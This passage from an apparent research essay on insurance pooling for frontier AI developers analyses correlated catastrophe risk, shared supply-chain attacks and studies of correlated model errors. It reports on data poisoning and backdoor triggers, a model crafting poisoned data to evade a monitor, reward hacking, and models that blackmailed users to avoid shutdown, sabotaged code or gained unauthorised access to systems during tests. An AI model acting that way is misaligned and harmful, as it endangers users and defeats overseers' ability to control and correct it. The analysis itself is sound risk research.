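Fontana and colleagues prove that every possible pattern of failures with a given p and ρ is a blend of simple patterns like these two, in which the number of failures takes at most three values. This lets them calculate the best and worst tail losses consistent with what a lender knows. *Robust Bernoulli Mixture Models for Credit Portfolio Risk* (2024) also calculates upper and lower bounds, because defaults are too rare to provide much data. Lenders need a range even with records of thousands of defaults, so a developers' pool that published a single figure for its worst-case loss would be claiming to know more than lenders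 do.

Correlation can also mislead when losses vary in size, because everyday losses can dominate the calculation. Suppose each of the six developers has routine legal and customer losses, independent of the others', with a standard deviation of $3 billion a year. Once in 1,000 years, a shared catastrophe costs each of them another $20 billion. The correlation between two developers' yearly losses is then only 0.04, and the effective number is almost five, even though the catastrophe that could destroy the pool hits every member at once. Twenty years of accounts would probably show no correlation, since there is a 98% chance that they would not include the catastrophe.

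Tail dependence is the tendency of extreme losses to coincide even when ordinary ones do not. *The Unholy Trinity* (Kousky and Cooke, 2009), a paper on managing catastrophe risk, treats it as one of three problems that need their own methods of measurement. The others are fat tails, meaning a relatively high chance of enormous losses, and micro-correlations, meaning correlations so small that an analyst might dismiss them.

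Micro-correlations between customers' losses can produce a large correlation between developers' losses. Suppose two developers each have 10,000 customers, and the correlation between any two customers' losses is 0.01, whichever developer they use. Within each developer's total, the independent variation in customers' losses mostly averages out, so the total varies mainly because of factors that affect all the customers. The correlation between the two developers' total losses is therefore 0.99.

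This depends on customers of different developers being as closely linked as customers of the same developer. Suppose two customers of the same developer have a correlation of 0.5 because they rely on the same model, while two customers of different developers still have a correlation of 0.01. The developers' totals then have a correlation of only 0.02, because with this many customers it is roughly the second correlation divided by the first. Tests of how often rival models make the same mistakes give some evidence about the correlation between customers of different developers, but a low value is reassuring only if the correlation between customers of the same developer is much higher.

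### When one loss can outweigh all the others

So far, we have assumed that each catastrophe has a fixed cost. Real catastrophes vary enormously in size, and if the largest are common enough, pooling can fail even when members' losses are independent.

Insurers often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss larger than x is proportional to 1/x^α. The exponent α, called the tail index, sets how quickly large losses become rare. A loss ten times as large is a hundred times as rare if α is 2, but only five times as rare if α is 0.7. If α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, so the formula for the effective number no longer applies. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite too, so in practice the average recorded loss keeps climbing as larger losses arrive.

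Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collect estimates of the tail index from many fields. Studies of nuclear accidents and of cyber losses both put it between 0.6 and 0.7, while estimates for earthquakes range from 0.6 to 1.5. These estimates are rough. In a study of banks' operational losses, six of eight business lines had estimates below 1, but only two were significantly below it. Nobody can yet measure a tail index for AI catastrophes, but the two most common comparisons are nuclear accidents and cyberattacks, and the estimates for both are in the dangerous range below 1.

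Suppose six firms with independent losses of this kind share them equally. When tails are heavy, a huge total almost always comes from a single huge loss, so a member's share exceeds some large amount x roughly when one of the six losses exceeds 6x. Each loss is 1/6^α times as likely to exceed 6x as to exceed x. With six such losses, pooling multiplies a member's chance of owing more than x by 6^(1 − α).

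Pooling cuts the chance to a sixth if α is 2, leaves it unchanged if α is 1, and raises it by about 70% if α is 0.7.

For example, suppose each firm has a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that costs at least $1 billion, with a tail index of 0.7, and can pay $50 billion before it goes bankrupt. On its own, a firm goes bankrupt about once in 1,500 years. In the pool, a loss above $300 billion bankrupts all six firms at once, about once in 900 years. A careful firm would be safer outside the pool, even though its rivals' accidents are independent of its own.

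For Pareto losses with an infinite average, Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) prove an exact version of this result in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*. An equal share of several independent losses is at least as likely as one whole loss to exceed any given amount. Anyone who prefers to lose less should therefore decline to share, however cautious they are. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) reports that later work extended the result to some losses that tend not to be large at the same time.

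No loss can be infinite, since there is only so much money in the world. Chen and Wang accept this objection to infinite-mean models, but reply that these models often fit the recorded losses better, and that if an analyst cuts off the tail, the answer may depend on where the cut is made. The objection is stronger for a pool, because contracts and bankruptcy limit what members pay.

The effect of pooling depends on whether losses are limited before or after they are shared. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) examines both cases. If a firm goes bankrupt when its share becomes too large, the limit applies after sharing, and pooling still makes large payments more likely. If the pool instead caps what it pays for any one member's loss, the limit applies before sharing. The average shared loss is then finite, and risk-averse members benefit from diversification again.

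In the six-firm example, a limit of $100 billion per loss would cap each member's share of the pool's payout for any single catastrophe at $16.7 billion. The firm that caused a larger loss would bear the rest until it went bankrupt, and the victims would bear whatever remained. The limit would make the pool safe for its members only by leaving the worst catastrophes mostly uncovered.

Heavy tails can also stop a useful pool from forming. In *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2009) model insurers with limited liability, whose owners cannot lose more than they have put in. For some heavy-tailed risks, sharing makes insurers worse off if only a few take part, but better off if many do. No insurer wants to join until enough others have, so catastrophes can go uninsured even though the market has enough capital to cover them. Ibragimov and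 colleagues suggest that a central agency could bring the insurers in together.

A government could make membership in an AI pool compulsory, as Congress did for reactor operators. But this would work only if there were enough potential members with independent risks, and an industry with six leading developers may not have them. Even if all six joined at once, they might need insurers from outside the industry to share the losses before pooling made any of them safer.

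## What do frontier developers share that could make them fail together?

Frontier developers train on much of the same text, buy from some of the same suppliers, and publish safety techniques that their rivals adopt. A defect in any of these shared inputs could affect several members of an insurance pool at once. We can't calculate a beta factor because there have been no AI catastrophes, but we can trace each input from its source to the developers, look for points where a defect would stop spreading, and judge whether the defects that get through would cause a catastrophe or only a brief disruption.

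Insurers have begun to list what could make frontier developers fail together. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) distinguish dependence on a few suppliers from weaknesses in the technology itself, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that makes a model ignore its safety training) that works on every developer's models. They know of only proof-of-concept attacks on such universal weaknesses, none of which caused a major loss. They also say that developers rebuild much of their technology every few months, so many flaws disappear before anyone can exploit them. This protects developers more from software bugs than from a flawed training method, because each new model trained the same way may have the same flaw.

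### Web data and data vendors

Frontier developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. An attacker who wants to tamper with several models can therefore alter pages that all the developers are likely to collect, without breaking into any of the companies. This is called data poisoning. Its usual aim is to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model encounters a trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

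In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of a model's training data to poison it. Researchers used to assume so, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, intended to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

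One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size tested. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data. If this holds for frontier models, a developer with ten times as much data as its rivals is no safer from poisoning, and one set of poisoned pages could affect them all.

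The team found the same pattern when they poisoned a later stage of training in Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trigger made the models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, so the same kind of attack worked on models from two rival developers.

These results fall far short of showing that a backdoor could cause a catastrophe. The models were small by frontier standards, and the team did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the safety training that a commercial model receives. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Earlier studies found that some backdoors survive safety training, but under conditions unlike those at a frontier developer.

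Developers also screen their training data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested such screening by having Anthropic's model Claude write data that would make a small research model misbehave and would get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude succeeded after enough attempts. However, it could practise against the monitor, which an outside attacker normally could not do, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. If other developers use similar monitors, theirs may have similar gaps, but the experiment did not test any other developer's monitor.

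Screening each dataset in isolation may not be enough. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on poisoned data that had little or no effect alone but created a backdoor once they added clean, contrasting data. In one experiment, the hidden behaviour was a harmless habit of answering in German. A model trained on 5,000 poisoned examples alone never did this. With 100,000 clean examples added, the model did it 72% of the time when the trigger was present. In another experiment, the rate of misaligned answers under one prompt rose from about 7% to 16%.

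A dataset that one developer has tested and found harmless could therefore still damage a rival's model, so developers in a pool cannot safely rely on one another's checks. But because the result also depends on what else each developer trains on, one bad dataset is less likely to damage every model. The choice of model also mattered. With 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B answered in German at most 4% of the time, while Google's Gemma 3 4B did so 74% of the time in one run.

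Developers also buy data from the same vendors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are all customers of Mercor, a start-up that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help produce training data. In spring 2026, Mercor confirmed a data breach linked to malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library for connecting applications to AI models (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). A hacking group claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations (The Next Web, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*, 2026). The breach may have exposed some of the developers' training methods.

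An intrusion at one vendor caused trouble for three frontier developers. The intruders apparently copied information, which is embarrassing and expensive but doesn't make a model dangerous. Intruders who altered the data could do more harm, because developers trust the data they buy. But they would have to tamper with each customer's project, or with material the vendor reuses, to reach all three customers.

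Each developer also has data that its rivals lack. Google has YouTube, Meta has its social networks, and SpaceX's AI division has posts on X. Souly and colleagues found that extra clean text offers little protection against poisoning, so private data does not remove the threat from poisoned web text. Private data helps mainly by giving an attacker fewer ways to reach every developer at once.

### Model design and training methods

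Almost every frontier model is a transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Developers also train their models in broadly similar stages. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text. It then learns from examples of good answers and from ratings of its own answers. Finally, in reinforcement learning, it attempts many tasks and receives a reward when it does well. Developers keep the details secret, but the main ideas spread because researchers change employers and publish papers.

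The same flawed method can affect several developers even if no file, supplier or attacker connects them. Suppose developers reward their models for writing software that passes automatic tests. A model may learn to write good software, or it may learn to cheat on the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. Each developer could produce a model that cheats without seeing a rival's model.

There is some evidence that models from different developers pick up similar faults. In 2025, researchers put models from across the industry into fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more kinds of failure in frontier models acting as autonomous agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Researchers designed these experiments to bring out bad behaviour. The similarity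 could also come from training on the same web text, which includes stories about machines that resist being switched off.

Models from different developers also seem to generalise from bad examples in similar ways. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving incorrect advice, misbehaves on unrelated subjects too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers have produced the effect in models of different families and sizes, using several training approaches. Two developers could therefore make different mistakes in their training data and end up with similar problems.

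A developer's own training may also remove a defect it shares with others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) reports that training on a few hundred benign examples restored a misaligned model's good behaviour. This suggests that ordinary later training might remove a shared defect at one developer even if it remained at another. But the researchers already knew that their model was misaligned. A developer that doesn't know might train its model to behave better in its own tests while leaving the defect in situations those tests don't cover.

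Developers respond differently once they find a problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes new training that Anthropic developed for its own models after the blackmail experiments. A rival could copy the idea or invent another. Over time, different solutions make the models less alike, unless one works so well that everyone adopts it.

A flaw in a shared method wouldn't necessarily cause losses at every developer at once. Finding it at one developer might leave time to check the others, as happened with the corrosion in France's reactors. Developers would have that time if the first failure were small, the affected company explained it openly, and rivals could fix the same flaw before it harmed anyone. They would have far less time if an attacker found the flaw first.

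### Safety techniques and outside evaluators

Safety techniques spread even more freely than other methods, since a developer gains little by keeping its rivals unsafe. Anthropic has published Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models, and in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. Developers also protect their models in the same general ways, by training them to refuse dangerous requests, screening inputs and outputs with smaller models, and watching for suspicious behaviour.

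This sharing can make every developer safer and still make a pool harder to fund. Suppose the six firms in the earlier example, each with an independent 1% yearly chance of a $20 billion catastrophe, all adopt the same safety technique. It halves each firm's risk to 0.5%, but anything that defeats it at one firm defeats it at all six. The pool's expected loss falls from $1.2 billion a year to $600 million, and the chance of any catastrophe in a year falls from 5.9% to 0.5%. But the pool's 1-in-250-year loss rises from $20 billion to $120 billion. The example is extreme, since real firms would keep some protections of their own, but it shows why a pool should not discourage members from sharing safety work just to reduce correlation.

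The same organisations often test models from several developers. They include the research groups METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If one of these evaluators misses a dangerous ability, several developers may release models that have it, each believing that an independent expert has checked for it.

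An evaluator's blind spot matters most when the models already have the same flaw. Suppose two developers each have a 10% chance of building a model with a dangerous flaw, and testing has a 20% chance of missing it. Each developer then has a 2% chance of releasing a flawed model. The chance that both do so depends on what they have in common:

| What the developers have in common | Chance that both release a flawed model | Correlation |
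|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.04% | 0 |
| The evaluator's blind spot | 0.2% | 0.08 |
| The flaw | 0.4% | 0.18 |
| Both | 2% | 1 |

Sharing an evaluator only modestly increases the correlation between developers' failures if they make different mistakes. If they make the same mistake, a second evaluator with different tests would reduce that correlation considerably.

Evaluators also differ in how much they can see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. The reviewers made no redactions and did not change their conclusions, and they expect different terms in future. A reviewer who depends on a developer's account tends to miss whatever the developer missed. This weakens the check, but the resulting errors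 are more likely to vary from one developer to another.

Testing can also cause harm directly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same evaluation partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The models were also running without some of their usual safeguards, as is standard for such tests.

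Anthropic described only its own models, but the same mistake could affect several developers at once if they bought tests from the same partner. Fixing one configuration would not remove all of the risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that another Claude model took unauthorised actions during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic blamed both poor operational security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The harm from a shared evaluator's mistake would therefore depend partly on how each developer had trained its model.

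### Chips, cloud services and open-source software

Most frontier developers use Nvidia's chips. The main exception is Google, which designs its own. Anthropic uses Google's chips too, along with chips from Amazon and Nvidia. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes advanced chips for both Nvidia and Google, so a war or an earthquake that stopped its factories would delay every large American developer's plans.

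Such a delay would be expensive, but it would not cause existing models to harm anyone. A more dangerous defect would be a security flaw in a widely used chip that let attackers copy a model's weights, its learned numbers. Developers using different chips would be partly protected, and a developer that used several kinds could move its most sensitive work to unaffected chips until the flaw was fixed.

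Cloud services are similarly concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on, according to Trout and colleagues. Google and Meta have their own large data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, each from more than one company. An outage at a single cloud company would therefore affect these developers to different degrees.

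Developers can also depend on the same web infrastructure company. Cloudflare delivers web pages and protects sites from attack, and about 20% of the world's websites use it. On 18 November 2025, it had what its chief executive called its worst outage since 2019. The affected services included OpenAI's ChatGPT and Sora, and users also reported problems with Claude, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025).

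A routine database change caused the outage, as Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*. The change doubled the size of a file that helps Cloudflare tell human visitors from bots. Cloudflare sends this file to machines across its network every few minutes, and the new version exceeded a size limit in the software that read it. Failures began at about 11:20 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were working normally by 17:06.

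The same bad file had different effects on two versions of Cloudflare's software. The newer version crashed, so visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, which could lead websites to block real people. Rival developers that receive the same defective input might likewise fail in different ways, perhaps one visibly and another unnoticed.

The outage is good evidence that one error can interrupt two leading developers on the same day, but weak evidence that they could cause a catastrophe together. People lost access to the models for a few hours, but the models did not change. A similar outage could be more serious if hospitals or power companies came to rely on AI constantly. Trout and colleagues note that most companies building applications on AI models keep a backup from a second provider, but the backup does not help if both providers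 fail at once.

Open-source software offers an attacker a more direct way into several companies. In the LiteLLM attack that led to the Mercor breach, hackers compromised a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used, which let them insert malicious code into LiteLLM itself. The harmful versions were available for only 40 minutes but may have reached 2,500 organisations, according to an estimate in SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). The possible victims included Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business, both of which supply frontier developers. The estimate comes from reconstructed data, so it measures exposure better than damage.

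In May 2026, a second attack hit two AI developers at almost the same time. Hackers compromised TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites, and used a worm that spread from one software package to others. The affected TanStack components had tens of millions of downloads a week, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices and stole a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The repositories also contained certificates that prove an application comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced those certificates. It found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data, production systems or intellectual property.

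In a security notice, the French AI company Mistral traced its own incident to one developer's device (Mistral, 2026). The attackers published altered versions of Mistral's software, some of which could steal credentials from anyone who used them. Mistral removed each set of altered versions within about three hours and found no effect on its wider infrastructure.

This is the clearest known example of one cause harming two AI developers, although Mistral might not belong to a pool of frontier developers. OpenAI was already introducing settings that would have blocked the malicious download, but the two affected devices had not yet received them. A company that had finished the same rollout just a few weeks earlier might have avoided the harm.

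In October, an attacker distributed another malicious version of LiteLLM using a key the project had accidentally published in May. The project had removed the file containing the key but hadn't cancelled the key itself. The malicious version had about 49,000 downloads in roughly two hours, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models they could access.

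So far, the known damage has mostly been stolen credentials and data, and companies can often contain it by replacing passwords and keys. A catastrophe would require much deeper access, such as the ability to steal the weights of several powerful models or alter the software that trains or monitors them. Developers can make both harder by keeping these systems away from ordinary employees' devices and by checking outside software before they install it.

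### Which of these could lead to a catastrophe?

The shared inputs most likely to cause an interruption differ from those most likely to cause a catastrophe. The table ranks the inputs by how plausibly each could lead to a joint catastrophe, starting with the most plausible.

| Shared input | What would still have to go wrong |
|---|---|
| Training methods and safety techniques | The same dangerous flaw survives every developer's own training and tests |
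| Open-source software | Attackers reach model weights or training systems at several developers before anyone stops them |
| Web data and data vendors | Poisoned data passes several companies' filters, survives later training and teaches something truly dangerous |
| Outside evaluators | Several models already have a dangerous flaw, or a testing mistake gives several dangerous models access to real systems |
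| Chips and cloud services | Essential services cannot cope without AI, or a hardware flaw exposes several developers' models |

Training methods and safety techniques come first because they can fail without an attacker and because a flaw in them affects how a model uses all of its abilities. They should be considered together because a flawed training method is much less dangerous if safety techniques catch the result, and a weak safety technique matters less if the model has no hidden flaws. Both could fail at several developers for the same reason, since the techniques often come from the same research.

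Shared training methods seem a greater risk than shared software, because a company can separate its most important systems from the rest more easily than it can separate a model from the method that produced it. There is still a reasonable case for ranking software first, since it alone has already given attackers a way into more than one AI developer within days, though the developers contained those attacks before they reached anything that could cause mass harm. Software could become the greater risk if developers let AI agents install packages and manage training systems with little supervision, because one malicious package might then reach the most sensitive systems much faster.

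Poisoned data ranks lower because an attacker would have to get past several companies' private filters and training without being able to test the result. A vendor's employee, or an intruder who stayed in the vendor's systems for months, would have a better chance than someone who could only alter web pages. Evaluators rank lower still because their failure is usually to miss a danger that came from somewhere else, although the table of two developers shows how much that can matter when both share the danger.

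The inputs also differ in how quickly they could harm several developers. A compromised software package can reach several companies in an afternoon, while a flaw in a training method might cause a catastrophe at one developer this year and at another three years later. A pool could recover between two such losses if its members had time to rebuild their funds, but they would not have that time if the first catastrophe showed attackers how to exploit the same flaw in every other model.

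## How often do models from different developers fail in the same way?

Rival models may have the same flaws because their developers share data and methods. Researchers can partly check this by giving the models the same tests. Models from different developers make the same mistakes considerably more often than they would if their errors were independent. Part of this overlap arises because some questions are hard for every model, and it is debatable whether that part should count as failing together. The tests mostly cover everyday mistakes, so they are weak evidence about how often several developers would cause a catastrophe in the same year.

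### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Engineers have worried since the 1970s that ordinary programs written by different people might fail together. Some safety-critical systems run several such programs for the same job and act on the majority's answer. If three programs each fail in 1 case out of 1,000 and their failures are independent, at least two fail together in only about 3 cases per million.

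Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 tests. They ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

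The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 127 expected if failures were independent, according to a calculation in the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Students at different universities still made the same mistakes. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from the University of California, Irvine, failed in all of those cases too.

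Some of the shared mistakes were about geometry. The programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked for only one of these angles. Most of the students had little work experience, but the most experienced real-time programmer among them also made several of the same mistakes as others.

People can make the same mistakes without any contact because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 1% of cases are hard, and two programs each fail a random 10% of the hard cases and none of the easy ones. Each program then fails 1 case in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail 1 case in a million. But they both fail 1% of the hard cases, which is 1 case in 10,000 overall. That is a hundred times as often, and the correlation between their failures is about 0.1.

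This holds for any mixture of easy and hard cases. Let θ be the chance that a program fails a particular case. The chance that two programs both fail a randomly chosen case is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ across cases. Whenever difficulty varies, this variance is above zero, so the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

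Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with coding agents running 23 models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They gave each model the original specification and asked it to write the program in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. In the million cases that followed, two or more of the programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

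A geometry error again caused the failures. Many of the agents needed the smallest circle that contains three points, but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. In 158 pairs, the two programs came from different agents and had both failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, they had failed in exactly the same cases. However, none of the admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed, so the error affected several companies' models but not all.

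Majority voting still reduced failures. The average program failed 387 times in the million cases, while the average group of three failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program in a group had made and left those that two or three shared. Similarly, a pool could pay for a failure at one developer even if it could not pay for one that affected them all.

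### Wrong answers on the same questions

Most of the evidence about AI models comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. Stanford's leaderboard, Helm, had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the one run by the AI company Hugging Face had 349 models and 12,032 questions. For every pair of models, they looked at the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

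On Helm, when both models in a pair answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question there has three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would agree 33% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong answers, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Nearly every pair exceeded the random rate on both leaderboards.

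Kim and colleagues then looked at which pairs of models agreed most. On Helm, two average models from different companies agreed on 60% of their shared errors. According to their regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 74%. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, which mostly lists models that anyone can download, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points and coming from the same company added nearly 7.

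The effect of accuracy is bad for a pool because its members would be the companies with the most accurate models. But part of the effect may come from mistakes in the benchmark's answer key, which would be less worrying. Very accurate models are marked wrong on few questions, and the key may be wrong on some of those. Two good models would then choose the same correct answer, and the benchmark would count it as a shared error.

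Two models can agree more often when both are wrong and still share fewer mistakes, if they are both wrong less often. Suppose two older models are both wrong on 20% of questions and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. They make the same mistake on 12% of all questions. If two newer models are both wrong on only 5% of questions and choose the same wrong answer in 74% of those cases, they make the same mistake on 3.7% of all questions.

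Kim and colleagues also found unexpectedly similar pairs of models. For example, one model from Google and one from Writer, a smaller company, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although neither company had announced a connection. An insurer therefore could not rely on public information to identify related models.

Very different models might give the same wrong answer to a question because that answer is especially tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this using 38 newer models and ten benchmarks, with each model answering every question five times. For each pair of models, the study used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. The average pair still shared more wrong answers than this estimate predicted, scoring about 0.14 on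 a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The correction did not remove the tendency of all models to fail on hard questions, so difficulty may explain some of the remaining overlap.

Tieman and Markou could partly predict which models would fail together by comparing how the models write. They collected each model's answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better a file-compression program could shrink two models' answers together than separately. Models with similar habits share patterns that the program can store once. After they adjusted for how often each model uses each character, the most similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance, with an excess of 0.167, but so did the least similar pairs, with an excess of 0.086. This test would be a practical way for an insurer to compare the members of a pool because it doesn't require access to their training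 data or code.

Members of a pool also need to know how often all of them fail together, not just two of them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The best model failed 16.4%, so nearly a third of its failures were on problems that every other model also failed.

Chen then used the correlations between pairs of models to predict what share of the problems all 67 would fail. Even a statistical model that used each pair's own correlation predicted only 2.3%, less than half the true figure. The error was negligible for two models and grew as Chen added more. It would therefore be smaller for a small pool of developers than for 67 models, but the pool would still need to measure joint failures directly.

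The form of the questions mattered even more. When Chen gave models 79 difficult multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right. Chen then removed the choices and had the models write their own answers, and every model failed the same 10 questions. When dozens of models choose from a short list, one will often be right by luck. Customers rarely give a model a list of possible answers, so multiple-choice leaderboards may make joint failure look rarer than it is in practice. However, a panel of five AI models graded the written answers, and these graders may have had blind spots of their own.

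Using models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. In a smaller group of 15 leading and cheaper models, the correlation between two models' errors on a mix of fairly easy tests was 0.53 if they came from the same company and 0.46 if they did not. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

### Forecasts and open-ended answers

Forecasting questions avoid one weakness of benchmarks because real events determine the answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Spiro already knew the outcomes but did not include them in the prompts. Spiro defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

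The correlation between two models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Some models' training data might have included the outcomes, but removing the questions where this seemed likely left the average correlation almost unchanged. Spiro concludes that the three models act like a single forecaster with some noise, and notes that earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

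These correlations are high partly because both models' errors are calculated from the same outcomes. Suppose half the events happen, and two people choose their forecasts at random without reading the questions. If each person's forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2, their variance is 0.04, while the variance of the outcomes is 0.25. The correlation between the two people's errors is then 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, even though their forecasts are independent. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore not enough to show that the models reason alike.

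Spiro's better evidence is that all three models expected too many events to happen. On average, GPT-4o's forecasts were 12 percentage points too high, Claude's were 7 and Gemini's were 14. A company could not get rid of this bias by asking all three. These models are now old, however, and later ones may not have this bias.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) found much less similarity between models from two of the same developers. In the study, 47 people rated ten chatbots' answers to 62 questions against reference answers that experts had approved. Across the questions, the ratings for Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12. The average correlation among the other eight chatbots, which included ChatGPT, Grok, Llama and DeepSeek, was 0.90.

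The low figure for Claude and Gemini is the strongest evidence so far that two leading developers' models can differ a great deal. But the ratings measured how closely an answer matched a single reference answer, so a correct answer that took a different approach could score low. The other eight models averaged less than 2 out of 5, which is implausibly low for a measure of accuracy. They may have shared a style that differed from the experts'. The correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74 in one experiment and 0.12 in the other. The questions and model versions differed, but much of the gap probably comes from what the researchers counted as an error.

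### Should hard questions count?

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) critique measurements like those in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which Garg co-wrote. They argue that nobody can call models too similar, or a monoculture, without first deciding how much independent models would agree. Most earlier work estimated this from each model's accuracy alone, but Jo and colleagues also allowed for the difficulty of each question.

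They used item response theory, a method from educational testing. A model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability Φ(aθ + d), where d measures how easy the question is, a measures how well it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts any number into a probability. The method assumes that the models' answers are independent after accounting for ability and difficulty, so any remaining correlation is evidence that the models are unusually alike.

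When Jo and colleagues applied this to the two leaderboards, most of the excess correlations shrank greatly, and some became slightly negative. On this reading, the models agreed mainly because the same questions were hard for all of them.

But the method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own mistakes. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation, although those models probably have a lot in common. If all of them missed a question, the method classified it as hard. The similarity appeared only when they added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions. A pool that tested only its own members might likewise mistake shared failures for hard questions and find no correlation because the members were too alike.

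Jo and colleagues also prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some set of hidden factors would make the models look independent, so statistics alone cannot settle which factors to allow for. On Hugging Face, they found that models clustered more by who had made them than by what they were good at, and concluded that some of the similarity was real. On Helm, which covers the best-known commercial models, they could not tell whether the similarity was real.

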